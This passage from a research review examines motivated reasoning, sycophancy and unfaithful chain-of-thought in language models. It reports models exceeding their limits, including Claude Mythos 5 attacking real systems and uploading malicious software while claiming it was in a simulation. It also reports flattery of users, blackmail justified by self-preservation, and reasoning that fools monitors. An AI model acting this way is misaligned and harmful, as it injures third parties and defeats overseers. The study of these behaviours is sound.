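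The researchers kept about a fifth of each set for testing. For each remaining question, the model wrote 16 responses, each with some reasoning followed by a recommendation. A response scored 1 if it recommended the rewarded option and 0 if it didn't, with a small penalty for bad formatting. Training then made the best-scoring response more likely and the worst-scoring one less likely. The researchers went through the training questions ten times.

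The score didn't depend on the content of the reasoning. But training reinforced whole responses, so any reasoning that tended to lead to the rewarded recommendation also became more likely. Rewarding answers can thus bias the reasoning before them, even if the model doesn't represent a goal.

As training went on, the models increasingly gave reasons for not following contrary principles in the prompt. In one example, the principles required the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate payoff. It cited a principle about helpfulness and played down the larger reward, saying "I may not even need it in a year".

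To measure this, Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The ratings rose during training whichever option the researchers rewarded. One of the researchers rated 50 responses by hand, matching Gemini's score in 27 cases and coming within one point of it in 46. In one case, one of them gave a 1 and the other a 5. When the researchers split the scores into two groups, 1 to 2 and 3 to 5, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.80.

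The agreement is good, but all 50 responses came from one stage of one training run, and the human rater knew what the experiment was testing for. Gemini's input also included both the principles and the reasoning. A model that breaks its principles while claiming to follow them will usually seem to be making excuses, so a high rating may partly measure disobedience. Gemini also missed some cases, including the example above, which it scored as fully genuine.

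The experiment clearly meets two of the criteria, because the lean survived contrary instructions and reversed when the reward did. The lean can't have come from a cue in the prompt, since the prompt favored the opposite choice. But the evidence that it holds across tasks is weak, because the test questions came from the same sets as the training questions. Nobody knows whether the model trained to prefer quick payoffs would, for example, also recommend a shorter degree if the question presented the choice in an unfamiliar way.

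Part of the result may instead come from training a small model repeatedly on a few hundred similar questions, which could make it worse at following any instructions that weren't in its training. Compliance would then fall whichever answer was rewarded, and the bad arguments might come from a model that only partly follows the instruction to discuss its principles. Howe and Carroll could test this by adding an unrelated instruction to the prompt and checking whether the models stop following that too.

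Another problem is that the prompt in the main version asks the model to say what it believes the right answer is before it goes through the principles one by one. If it has already written "take the money now", the discussion that follows may be rationalization. Howe and Carroll reply that the model writes the whole response in one go, so it already knows, when it gives its first answer, that it will have to reconcile that answer with the principles. But a model could know that it will have to justify an answer without having reached that answer by reasoning.

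The researchers' second version of the prompt is a better reply. It told the models to follow the principles rigorously and didn't ask for their opinion first. The models complied more often on average, but in most settings compliance still fell during training, and motivated reasoning usually rose, though less smoothly. So the answer-first prompt exaggerated the effect but probably didn't create it. The researchers ran each experiment only once, on one model, so they don't know how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. They also found that motivated reasoning can convince automated monitors that a model has followed its instructions.

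### Is sycophancy a goal of winning approval?

Howe and Carroll deliberately rewarded one fixed answer. Developers don't usually set out to do that, but they often reward answers that people like, and people like agreement. If this left models with a goal of winning approval, it would be an unusual directional goal, because the favoured conclusion would change with the user.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. This suggests that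 reward can affect sycophancy, but the company changed more than one thing at once and was explaining its own mistake.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when this should happen. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, begins with people comparing pairs of answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the language model to score well on it without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is:

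new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user says something false, and before training the model would have agreed 30% of the time. If every agreeing answer gets one point more than every correcting answer, and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, which raises agreement to 54%. If correcting answers get the extra point instead, agreement falls to 14%. If the model was already confident of the facts and agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward for agreement raises that to less than 3%.

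To test whether real reward models favour agreeing with users or correcting them, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers and kept only the one with the highest score. With more answers to choose from, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher and less common on the others.

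This weakens the case for a goal, even though it looks like the reversal criterion. Choosing the best of several answers doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't have given the model a new goal, yet it produced the same drift. Shapira and colleagues did find more sycophancy in a model after reinforcement learning. A trained network may well generalize from many small rewards to something like "agree with the user", but the mathematics doesn't depend on that happening.

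The bias might begin with the people who compare the answers. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer a supportive answer even when they know it is wrong, or may share the user's mistake and mark down the answer that corrects it. In the second case, raters would be judging unwelcome evidence harshly, as the students in Lord, Ross and Lepper's study did, and the reward would pass this bias on to the model. Shapira and colleagues predict that models will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, but they haven't tested this.

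Other work suggests that human approval is less central. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models. Sycophancy rose from the first stage to the last in all three, but in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 most of the rise came before preference training. Much of it appeared during supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then added 7.2 percentage points in Tülu 3 and nothing in SmolLM3.

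In a third family, OLMo 3, the preference stage also had a large effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that it more than doubled how often the seven-billion-weight version changed its answer to a factual question when the user replied with something like "That's incorrect". Most of the increase came from training pairs in which one model wrote the preferred answer and a weaker one wrote the rejected answer, so the cause was apparently not that anyone preferred flattery.

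*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that, of the two models likely behind the jump, the larger is more than ten times as sycophantic as the smaller. Researchers couldn't find the sycophancy in the answers, and removing 30,000 suspicious pairs barely helped. OLMo 3 seems to have picked up the larger model's tendency from text that wasn't about agreeing with anyone. If so, a model can become sycophantic without being rewarded for pleasing a user.

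Sycophancy may not be a single tendency. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), models already lean towards an opinion stated in the question after pre-training, but they learn to abandon their own answer under pushback only in post-training. Post-training also made the models hold their answers more firmly in a single exchange, while the relative influence of different sources stayed about the same.

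*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined a network's attention heads, the parts that carry information from one token to another. The late heads that contribute most to agreement had almost identical effects before and after post-training, while the effects of the strongest early heads more than doubled. Post-training seems to have strengthened the input to a mechanism the model already had.

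If these behaviours came from a goal of winning approval, training that strengthened one would tend to strengthen the others. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, validating the user's feelings and avoiding direct advice both jumped during supervised fine-tuning, whereas accepting the user's framing of a question was already common in the pre-trained models. This looks more like several habits than one goal. A stronger test would be to tell the model that a particular user thinks better of people who contradict her. A model trying to win her approval should then disagree with her more, even without being told to, whereas a model that agrees out of habit should mostly keep agreeing.

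Even if a model really has the goal of winning approval, that goal doesn't have to produce motivated reasoning. A model that gives in when a user says "That's incorrect" may be treating the objection as evidence, or it may concede to that user but would still give anyone else its original answer.

### Discounting signs of the real internet

The most detailed case of apparent motivated reasoning in a recent model arose by accident. Anthropic, which develops Claude, was having its models tested on hacking exercises in which they break into a machine to find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. As Anthropic reported in July 2026, the exercise prompt gave the model a fictional scenario and told it that it had no internet access. But a configuration error had connected the exercises to the real internet, and the models attacked real organizations.

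In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install their tools, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. The July report mostly took such statements at face value and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. By late August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named "motivated reasoning" as one of the causes. The company's September assessment uses the term "biased reasoning" and concludes that the models read the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

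Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action in the incident, without the rest of the transcript. These copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real after 1% of its actions, described it as part of the simulation after 72%, and didn't raise the question after the rest.

This gap is weaker evidence of a wish than it appears. The fresh copies answered a direct question, while the original was busy with something else and often didn't say whether it thought it was in a simulation. More importantly, the original had good reason to expect a simulation, because its prompt said so and many of its training environments were simulations. A strong prior belief can make the same evidence look quite different, as with the two readers who disagreed about a policy.

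The strength of this excuse depends on how much evidence Mythos 5 encountered that the internet was real during its nearly 1,900 actions. Suppose it began 99% sure that it was in a simulation, and each independent sign of reality was five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The probability that the internet was real would be about 5% after one sign, 56% after three, and 86% after four.

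The signs weren't independent, though. If the testers had built a convincing copy of the whole internet, that would explain every realistic website and certificate, so after the first several, each new one would add little evidence. Another Claude model, which Anthropic was using internally for research, reached this conclusion after running its own tests. The idea is consistent, but the model should have given it a very low probability at the start, since hardly anyone would copy the internet for a single exercise. When Anthropic's researchers replayed this part of the session, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so the original conclusion wasn't a fluke.

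The change in Mythos 5's answers is harder to explain by prior belief. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around the time it decided to upload the package, it answered that they might up to 88% of the time. About 180 actions later, this had dropped to 15%, although the evidence for real effects had, if anything, grown stronger. A reasoner who started out too sure it was in a simulation should instead have become less sure.

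A goal of finishing the task would explain the drop, because after committing to the plan the model had more to lose by admitting that the targets were real. A tendency to build on its own earlier text would also explain it. The same pattern appeared when the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. Late in the transcript, the software replaced the long history with a summary to fit the context window, and the share of answers in which the model admitted a possible real effect rose from near zero to about 40%. The task was still the same, so something in the accumulated text must have been keeping that share low.

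The clearest sign of a directional bias is how Mythos 5 responded when the researchers pressed it. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1 and 2%. Across all the cases where it was asked this after admitting some chance of harm, it then claimed to be certain 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. The question made its earlier answer inconvenient but gave it no new evidence. Models do sometimes revise an answer just because someone asks again, so it would help to know how often Mythos 5 lowered its estimate after a neutral follow-up.

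It's less clear that Mythos 5 needed the belief. In replays, researchers added realistic details to what the model saw just before it committed to the upload. It then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. This fits Anthropic's other diagnosis, recklessness, better than it fits motivated reasoning. The model stopped taking its original route only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

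Some of the model's statements may also have been insincere. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that no operator would read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also found hints of unspoken doubt using tools that translate the model's internal activity into words, but these tools can produce false descriptions, and the company considers the results weak.

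Two comparisons across models are better explained by a goal than by a simple belief in simulations. In a separate incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company but carried on because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It stopped completely when the researchers added a note forbidding access. So the two models relied on different premises, and both happened to permit the attack. Opus 4.7's premise had some basis, since the prompt had set no limits on which systems it could search and the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target.

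The internal research model couldn't finish its task because its target had shut down partway through, so it looked for other machines and ended up breaking into one. When the researchers changed the instructions so that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed, it always did so within four turns of finding the target gone. The new instructions changed what the model stood to gain by continuing but gave it no evidence about whether the internet was real. An experimenter would do something similar to test for motivated reasoning in a person. The researchers would still need to check how the model interprets the same certificates and addresses when it has the option to stop.

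This model also admitted to bias, at least partly, every time the researchers asked. But they asked by telling it that it had accepted evidence for a simulation and explained away evidence against one. A sycophantic model would agree with that even if it were false.

If these models did have a goal, the prompt partly assigned it by telling them to find the flag. Training would have made them determined to finish, even at the expense of the evidence. Anthropic looked for the source of this behaviour but didn't find a single cause. Milder biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in about 2 to 4% of the training episodes it checked, but did not become more common as reinforcement learning went on. That differs from Howe and Carroll's result, perhaps because their reward always favoured one answer, while Anthropic's models trained on a wide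 mixture of tasks.

Anthropic reduced the bias, however, by training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 further with more exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, biased reasoning in new test scenarios fell from an average of about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the Mythos 5 that Anthropic released. The extra training may have weakened a drive to finish. It may also have taught the model that impossible tasks are normal, in which case a dead end would no longer be a reason to suspect that the flag was on the next machine.

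## Does a model need a plausible justification?

In Kunda's account, a person who can't find acceptable reasons for the conclusion she wants has to give it up. The reasoning that a language model writes before its answer could constrain the answer in the same way. But something else could also have fixed the answer before the model wrote its reasons, in which case the model is only rationalizing, however sensible those reasons look.

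Suppose a goal or hint would push a model to the favoured answer with probability g if nothing stood in the way, and the model can put together an acceptable case for that answer with probability s. Then, roughly:

if the reasoning is a gate: rate of favoured answers = g × s

if the reasoning is decoration: rate of favoured answers = g

Suppose g is 0.5, and an experimenter makes the answer harder to justify, so that s falls from 0.8 to 0.4. A gated model's rate drops from 40% to 20%, while a decorating model's rate stays at 50% and its reasons get worse. Unfortunately, making an answer harder to justify usually also makes the model more confident that the answer is wrong, which lowers g as well.

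An experimenter can also delete the model's written reasoning or replace it with an argument for a different answer. Neither edit should change the answer if the model doesn't depend on that reasoning, but the replacement should change it if the model needs a plausible justification. Deletion is harder to interpret because a model that needs a justification should fall back on the answer it would have given without the goal, but it might instead answer without checking for one. A model could also weigh reasons internally without writing them down, so these edits can only test whether it needs a written justification.

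### Following a hint

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models (Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B) multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The questions came from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, algebra, school science and common sense. For each question, they hinted at every option in turn. Some hints cited an expert, some put the hinted option in an earlier reply supposedly written by the model, and some put it in a tag labelled as the correct choice. Anthropic had used a similar design in 2025 to check whether models admit to using a hint.

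Mirtaheri and Belkin call a response "motivated" if the model switches to the hinted option, "resistant" if it keeps its original answer, and "aligned" if it had already chosen the hinted option without the hint. Models rarely switched to an option other than the hinted one, so most of the switches were probably not random.

The label "motivated" covers every switch to the hinted option, though, including sensible ones. Suppose a model thinks option A has a 60% chance of being right and the other four options have 10% each. An expert who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are spread evenly, picks B. By Bayes' rule:

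P(B, given the expert's choice) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.10 × 0.05) = 0.64

A model with only an accuracy goal should switch to B. If it had initially assigned a probability of 96% to A and 1% to each of the others, the same expert would raise B's probability to only about 14%, and the model should stay with A.

The models switched least on the algebra questions and much more often on the commonsense ones. A plausibility constraint would produce this pattern, because defending a wrong algebra answer requires a false step that checking the arithmetic would expose, while there is some argument for almost any option in a commonsense question. But the calculation above produces the same pattern without any need for a justification, provided the models were more confident in their algebra. The same two explanations apply to So's finding that models always escalate clear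 hazards.

Models switched most often when the hint was one of their own earlier replies and the user asked them to explain their reasoning. Such a user is nearly asking for a rationalization, so a model that gives one may only be doing what the user seems to want.

Tests on newer models have the same problem. Across thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, hints worked more often when they pointed to the right answer than to a wrong one. Right answers are presumably easier to justify. However, a correct hint counted only if the model had first got the question wrong without it. On about 41% of those questions, the model got the right answer at least once in a few more tries without the hint. Some models that seemed to follow a correct hint may therefore have solved the problem themselves on the second try.

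### What a model has settled before it writes

If the written reasoning doesn't help produce the answer, the answer should already exist in some form before the model starts writing. Researchers look for it in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. They train a probe, a small separate program, to predict something about the model's behaviour from those numbers.

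Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict, from the model's activations just before its first word of reasoning, whether it would switch to the hinted answer. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen switch above a randomly chosen non-switch. Guessing gives 50%, and the probes reached 65 to 82%. On the narrower task of separating motivated from aligned responses, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small model that had read the whole chain of thought. Probes trained on activations from the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

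This is good evidence that something relevant to the answer is in place early on, though it may not be the answer itself. A probe could do fairly well by detecting how unsure the model is about the question, since an unsure model is easier to sway. Similarly, a teacher can often predict which pupils will change their answers under pressure before the pupils have decided to. Mirtaheri and Belkin say that researchers still need to find out which features their probes rely on and whether those features cause the switch.

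Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had named. For Qwen3 on general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, a probe at one layer had an accuracy of 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, close to chance (0.25) in the middle, and 0.95 near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. At the end of the reasoning, the probes could also recover the hint when the model had rejected it. The return to the hint would fit a decorating model, which writes an argument and then takes its conclusion from the hint, but a model that compares its own result with the expert's suggestion before answering would presumably show the same pattern.

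Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, went further and changed the activations. They gave five small models yes-or-no questions without hints, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. On most tasks, probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 before the models wrote any reasoning, but on logical deduction the AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most on deduction, which suggests that the models worked out more of those answers as they wrote.

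The researchers then pushed the activations towards "yes" or "no" while the model wrote. This often flipped the answer, and more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did. Sometimes the model invented a premise to support its answer. When judging a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player. In other cases the model gave correct reasons but reached a conclusion that contradicted them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on the stand and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

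A working gate would have stopped the model from drawing that conclusion from those premises. Cox and colleagues had another model judge 200 steered responses, and it found that in 148 of them the conclusion didn't follow from the stated reasons. However, they kept steering the model through its final answer, so they may have forced the answer past a gate that works under normal conditions. Strong steering also made some of the writing incoherent.

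The same method largely failed on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Probes predicted the answer less accurately before the reasoning began on every task except spotting anachronisms, and steering hardly changed the answers. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models settle more of their answers during the written reasoning. Most leading models now reason this way, but much of the evidence that written reasoning is decoration comes from models that don't.

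### Working backwards from an answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a case of backward reasoning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the model can't calculate that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, the value needed to get 4. The researchers found internal features for the suggested 4 and for dividing by 5, and when they suppressed these features, the model moved away from 0.8. When the user suggested a different final answer, the model's reasoning ended at that answer instead.

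With an easier problem, which needed only the square root of 0.64, Claude did the calculation and kept the correct answer whatever the user suggested. So Claude followed the suggestion only when it had no result of its own. The cosine it invented for the harder problem made the steps consistent, since 0.8 times 5 is 4. Claude may have needed steps that led to its conclusion, or it may just be good at writing consistent arithmetic. Suggesting an answer of 40 would be a better test, because it would require a cosine of 8. No cosine is greater than 1, so a model that needs a plausible justification should reject the suggestion.

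Models also argue for convenient conclusions when nobody has suggested an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, pointing out that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. But it also answered no to the reversed question in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any practical sense.

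Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was much less accurate on one version, generally leaned towards yes or no on that type of question, and made its mistakes in that direction. GPT-4o mini met these criteria on 13.49% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%, or two pairs. In about half of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, the model changed only the facts it stated. For example, it might give a film different release dates in its two answers, so that both came out as yes.

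A different wording could also lead the model to recall different facts and so give a different answer. The reasoning would then be sincere, and the model would just have an unreliable memory. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model cited the same facts and changed only its argument, as Gemini did with hemispheres. They also found signs of the lean in the activations before the reasoning began. The lean is still a weak candidate for a directional goal, because it is hard to see what a model would gain from answering "no" to questions about rivers. A model with only pre-training also showed the lean, so rewards for pleasing people can't be the whole cause.

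One of their results seems to be the best sign in this literature that a model needs a plausible justification. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly less faithful when the researchers let it think for up to 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024. With the shorter limit, it gave at least one "unknown" answer on 27.1% of the questions, typically because it lacked the information. With the longer limit, it did so on only 6.5%, and on some questions it invented reasons for a yes or a no. The model may have avoided a definite answer until it had enough room to build a case for one. But the extra text may also just have given it more chances to guess, and the rate of unfaithful pairs was low with both limits.

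The same researchers found less encouraging evidence in competition mathematics. Some of the models' correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university contest, contained plainly illogical steps. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for n = 2, which failed, and then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. When the researchers showed the strongest models such steps from their own solutions in a separate session, the models classified them as clearly illogical.

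The plausibility constraint requires reasons that seem acceptable to the reasoner, but here the models relied on steps that they would themselves reject. People can also miss gaps in their own proofs that they would notice in someone else's, so this doesn't rule out a plausibility constraint in the models. But it suggests that any checking the models did while writing was much less strict than they were capable of.

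### Removing and rewriting the reasoning

The most direct way to test whether reasoning affects an answer is to change the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several such tests, including cutting the reasoning short and inserting mistakes. Cox and colleagues ran two similar tests on questions their models had answered correctly. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Answers changed much more often when they edited the reasoning slightly so that it implied the opposite answer, with between 52 and 78% flipping on the task of spotting anachronisms.

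Deleting the argument usually didn't change these models' answers, but a misleading argument often did. So the written reasons could affect an answer, even though the models didn't strictly need them to reach one. But they had no directional goal here, so the experiment can't show how they would treat a conclusion they were being pushed towards.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, show that whether an error in a model's reasoning leads to a wrong answer depends heavily on how hard the question is for the model. They took questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. They counted how often the error led to a wrong answer.

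| Type of question | Model's normal accuracy | Errors that carried through |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers put different kinds of errors in the mathematics problems than in the others, so they also compared like with like. Wrong numbers carried through in 64.5% of cases on a harder set of arithmetic problems, while misleading sentences carried through in 6.5% on school mathematics. How difficult a problem is for the model seems to matter far more than the kind of error.

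The written reasoning has almost no effect on a model's answers to easy questions, but it affects answers to hard ones a good deal. Hints also tend to work best where a model is unsure, so they probably have most of their effect on the questions where the reasoning matters. The easy questions in these studies may therefore understate how much motivated reasoning would affect answers. However, some of Jia and Mu's inserted errors confidently asserted a wrong answer. A model that follows such a sentence may be deferring to a confident claim, as it defers to an expert's hint, rather than following an argument.

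A model's reasoning can also affect its answer early on but have little effect later. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, stopped models after each sentence of their reasoning and asked for an answer. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. On average, Gemma 4 26B reached that point after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the benchmark, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, GPT-OSS kept its answer in 61% of runs when the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers before that point, compared with 95% when they altered a fifth of the numbers after it. They had selected cases where reasoning made a clear difference, so the early part was bound to have some effect, but the later part had strikingly little.

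That later part often contained phrases in which the model seemed to doubt or recheck its answer, but Scalena and colleagues found that these had little or no effect. In *Reasoning Theater*, by contrast, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B backtracked almost exclusively in responses where probes detected large shifts in what the model believed. They also found that the models settled easy recall questions long before the text revealed the answer, but reasoned more genuinely on difficult science questions.

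All of these tests have technical weaknesses. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) warns that a model may copy the line that states the answer and ignore the steps before it. Cox and colleagues avoided this by using misleading arguments that never stated a conclusion. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) found that deleting the lines that state the answer reduced accuracy little or not at all, even when the researchers also shuffled the sentences. It proposes that the text helps partly by placing related words close together, so reasoning could affect an answer without the model following it as an argument.

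Cutting the reasoning short has a different problem. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how important the reasoning is by cutting it at every point and averaging how much the probability of the answer differs from its final value. But *CRoS* (2026) points out that a cut removes information along with the argument, and that a model can raise its score by writing less useful text and guessing more. Models trained on two measures of this kind explicitly derived their answers in 27% and 30% of cases, compared with 74% for a model trained on a different measure.

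### Many small nudges

None of the tampering experiments so far included a hint or a goal. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) came closer to the question by taking reasoning that a model had written with a hint and putting it in a prompt without the hint. They used a 14-billion-weight model from the DeepSeek-R1 family and told it that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 questions where this made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give that answer, and for each one chose a chain of thought that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. Then they gave the model the question without the hint, added the first few sentences of that chain, and had it generate 100 continuations.

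The more sentences they moved, the more often the model reached the professor's answer, even though its prompt did not contain the hint. The rate usually climbed gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". At each point, the hint slightly biases which fact the model recalls, how it states that fact and whether it goes back to check. The word "Wait", which usually marks a second thought, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. People in Ditto's medical tests likewise checked less when their results were good.

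Small biases can add up to a large one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving some answer, and each of 20 choices it makes while reasoning multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.1. The odds rise by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, and the chance rises to about 43%, though no single sentence would look suspicious. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes informal tests in which even leading models often accepted such reasoning when asked to find the flaw, although they could easily answer the question on their own. The reasoning therefore seems to meet Kunda's standard of a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer.

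The experiment doesn't quite show that its own text led the original model to its answer. The model could have settled on the professor's answer at once, then written an argument that later led a copy without the hint to the same answer. It would help to run the reverse test, in which a model sees the hint but has to continue from reasoning written without it. If the professor's answer then becomes much rarer, the hint must have been working largely through the text.

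In scenarios where a model can blackmail someone, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences discouraging blackmail had almost no effect, while sentences with the same meaning that the model itself might have written at that point sometimes eliminated it. They warn that experiments that insert foreign text, as Cox and colleagues and Jia and Mu did, may therefore underestimate how much reasoning matters. They also warn that a reason that sounds like a motive can have little effect on what a model does. When four models wrote things like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", removing the idea from the rest of the reasoning barely changed how often they chose blackmail.

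### Which reading fits better

On easy questions, or once a model's answer has settled, the reasoning it writes is better described as decoration that doesn't affect the answer. But when a model is unsure, changing its reasoning often changes its answer. If a hint biased that reasoning, a copy of the model that reads the reasoning can pick up the same bias without ever seeing the hint.

There is much weaker evidence that a model gives up a favoured conclusion when it can't justify it. Resistance on algebra questions could come from certainty alone. Models also accepted steps that they would reject on a separate reading, and the models in Arcuschin's study changed a date when the real one didn't fit their conclusion. If a model can invent whatever fact it needs, s in the formula above is close to 1 for almost any factual question, and g × s is practically the same as g. In most of these experiments,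 a model that needs a justification but can nearly always produce one would behave just like a model that doesn't need one. People have a similar freedom when they rate themselves on vague traits like sensitivity, but they presumably find it harder to misremember a date on demand.

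## Do models search for evidence selectively?

A model that can invent a convenient fact, such as a date, has little need to search for one. But many models now work as agents that answer from documents, and an agent has to choose what to search for, what to open and when to stop. In people, directional goals are thought to affect these kinds of choices, which are easier to study in a model because the software can log each one.

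Much of the research adapts tests of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already thinks.

### The 2-4-6 task

The best-known test is in the psychologist Peter Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

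Suppose a student guesses that the rule is "even numbers rising by two". She tries 8-10-12, and Wason says yes. She learns little, because 8-10-12 also fits "any even numbers", "numbers rising by two" and many other rules. If she instead tries 1-2-3, which doesn't fit her guess, Wason still says yes, and she learns that her guess is wrong. The actual rule is any three numbers in increasing order, so she would never have discovered her mistake by trying only numbers that fit her guess.

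A set of numbers that fits the student's current guess is a compatible test, and one that doesn't is an incompatible test. Incompatible tests don't always help. If she had tried 6-4-2, for example, Wason would have said no, as her guess predicted.

Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. The six made an average of 1.79 incompatible tests for each compatible one, compared with 0.24 for the 22. The six also tried about twice as many sets before announcing anything (8 against 3.7), so they may have been more careful in general. After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted it in 16 of 31 cases. One student announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. After learning that this was wrong, the student tried three more sets and then announced the same rule in different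 words, saying that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third.

None of these students had any reason to want the rule to be about even numbers. They searched one-sidedly anyway.

### When it makes sense to test what you expect

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that the students were using a sensible method on a problem designed to make it fail. In this method, which they call positive testing, people check an idea about which things have a property by examining things that should have it if the idea is correct.

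Positive tests failed in Wason's task because any set of numbers that fit the usual guesses also fit the true rule, which was broader. If the student guesses "numbers rising by two" but the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", only a positive test can refute her guess. She could try 1-3-5, which fits her guess but not the true rule. A negative test can't refute her guess, because any set that breaks her rule also breaks the true one. If the true rule is "three even numbers", either kind of test could refute her guess. She can't know in advance which of these situations she is in.

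Klayman and Ha also worked out which kind of test is the better bet. Let p be the share of all cases that have the property, and suppose the guess picks out about as many cases as really have it. Then:

P(a positive test refutes the guess) = P(a negative test refutes the guess) × (1 − p) / p

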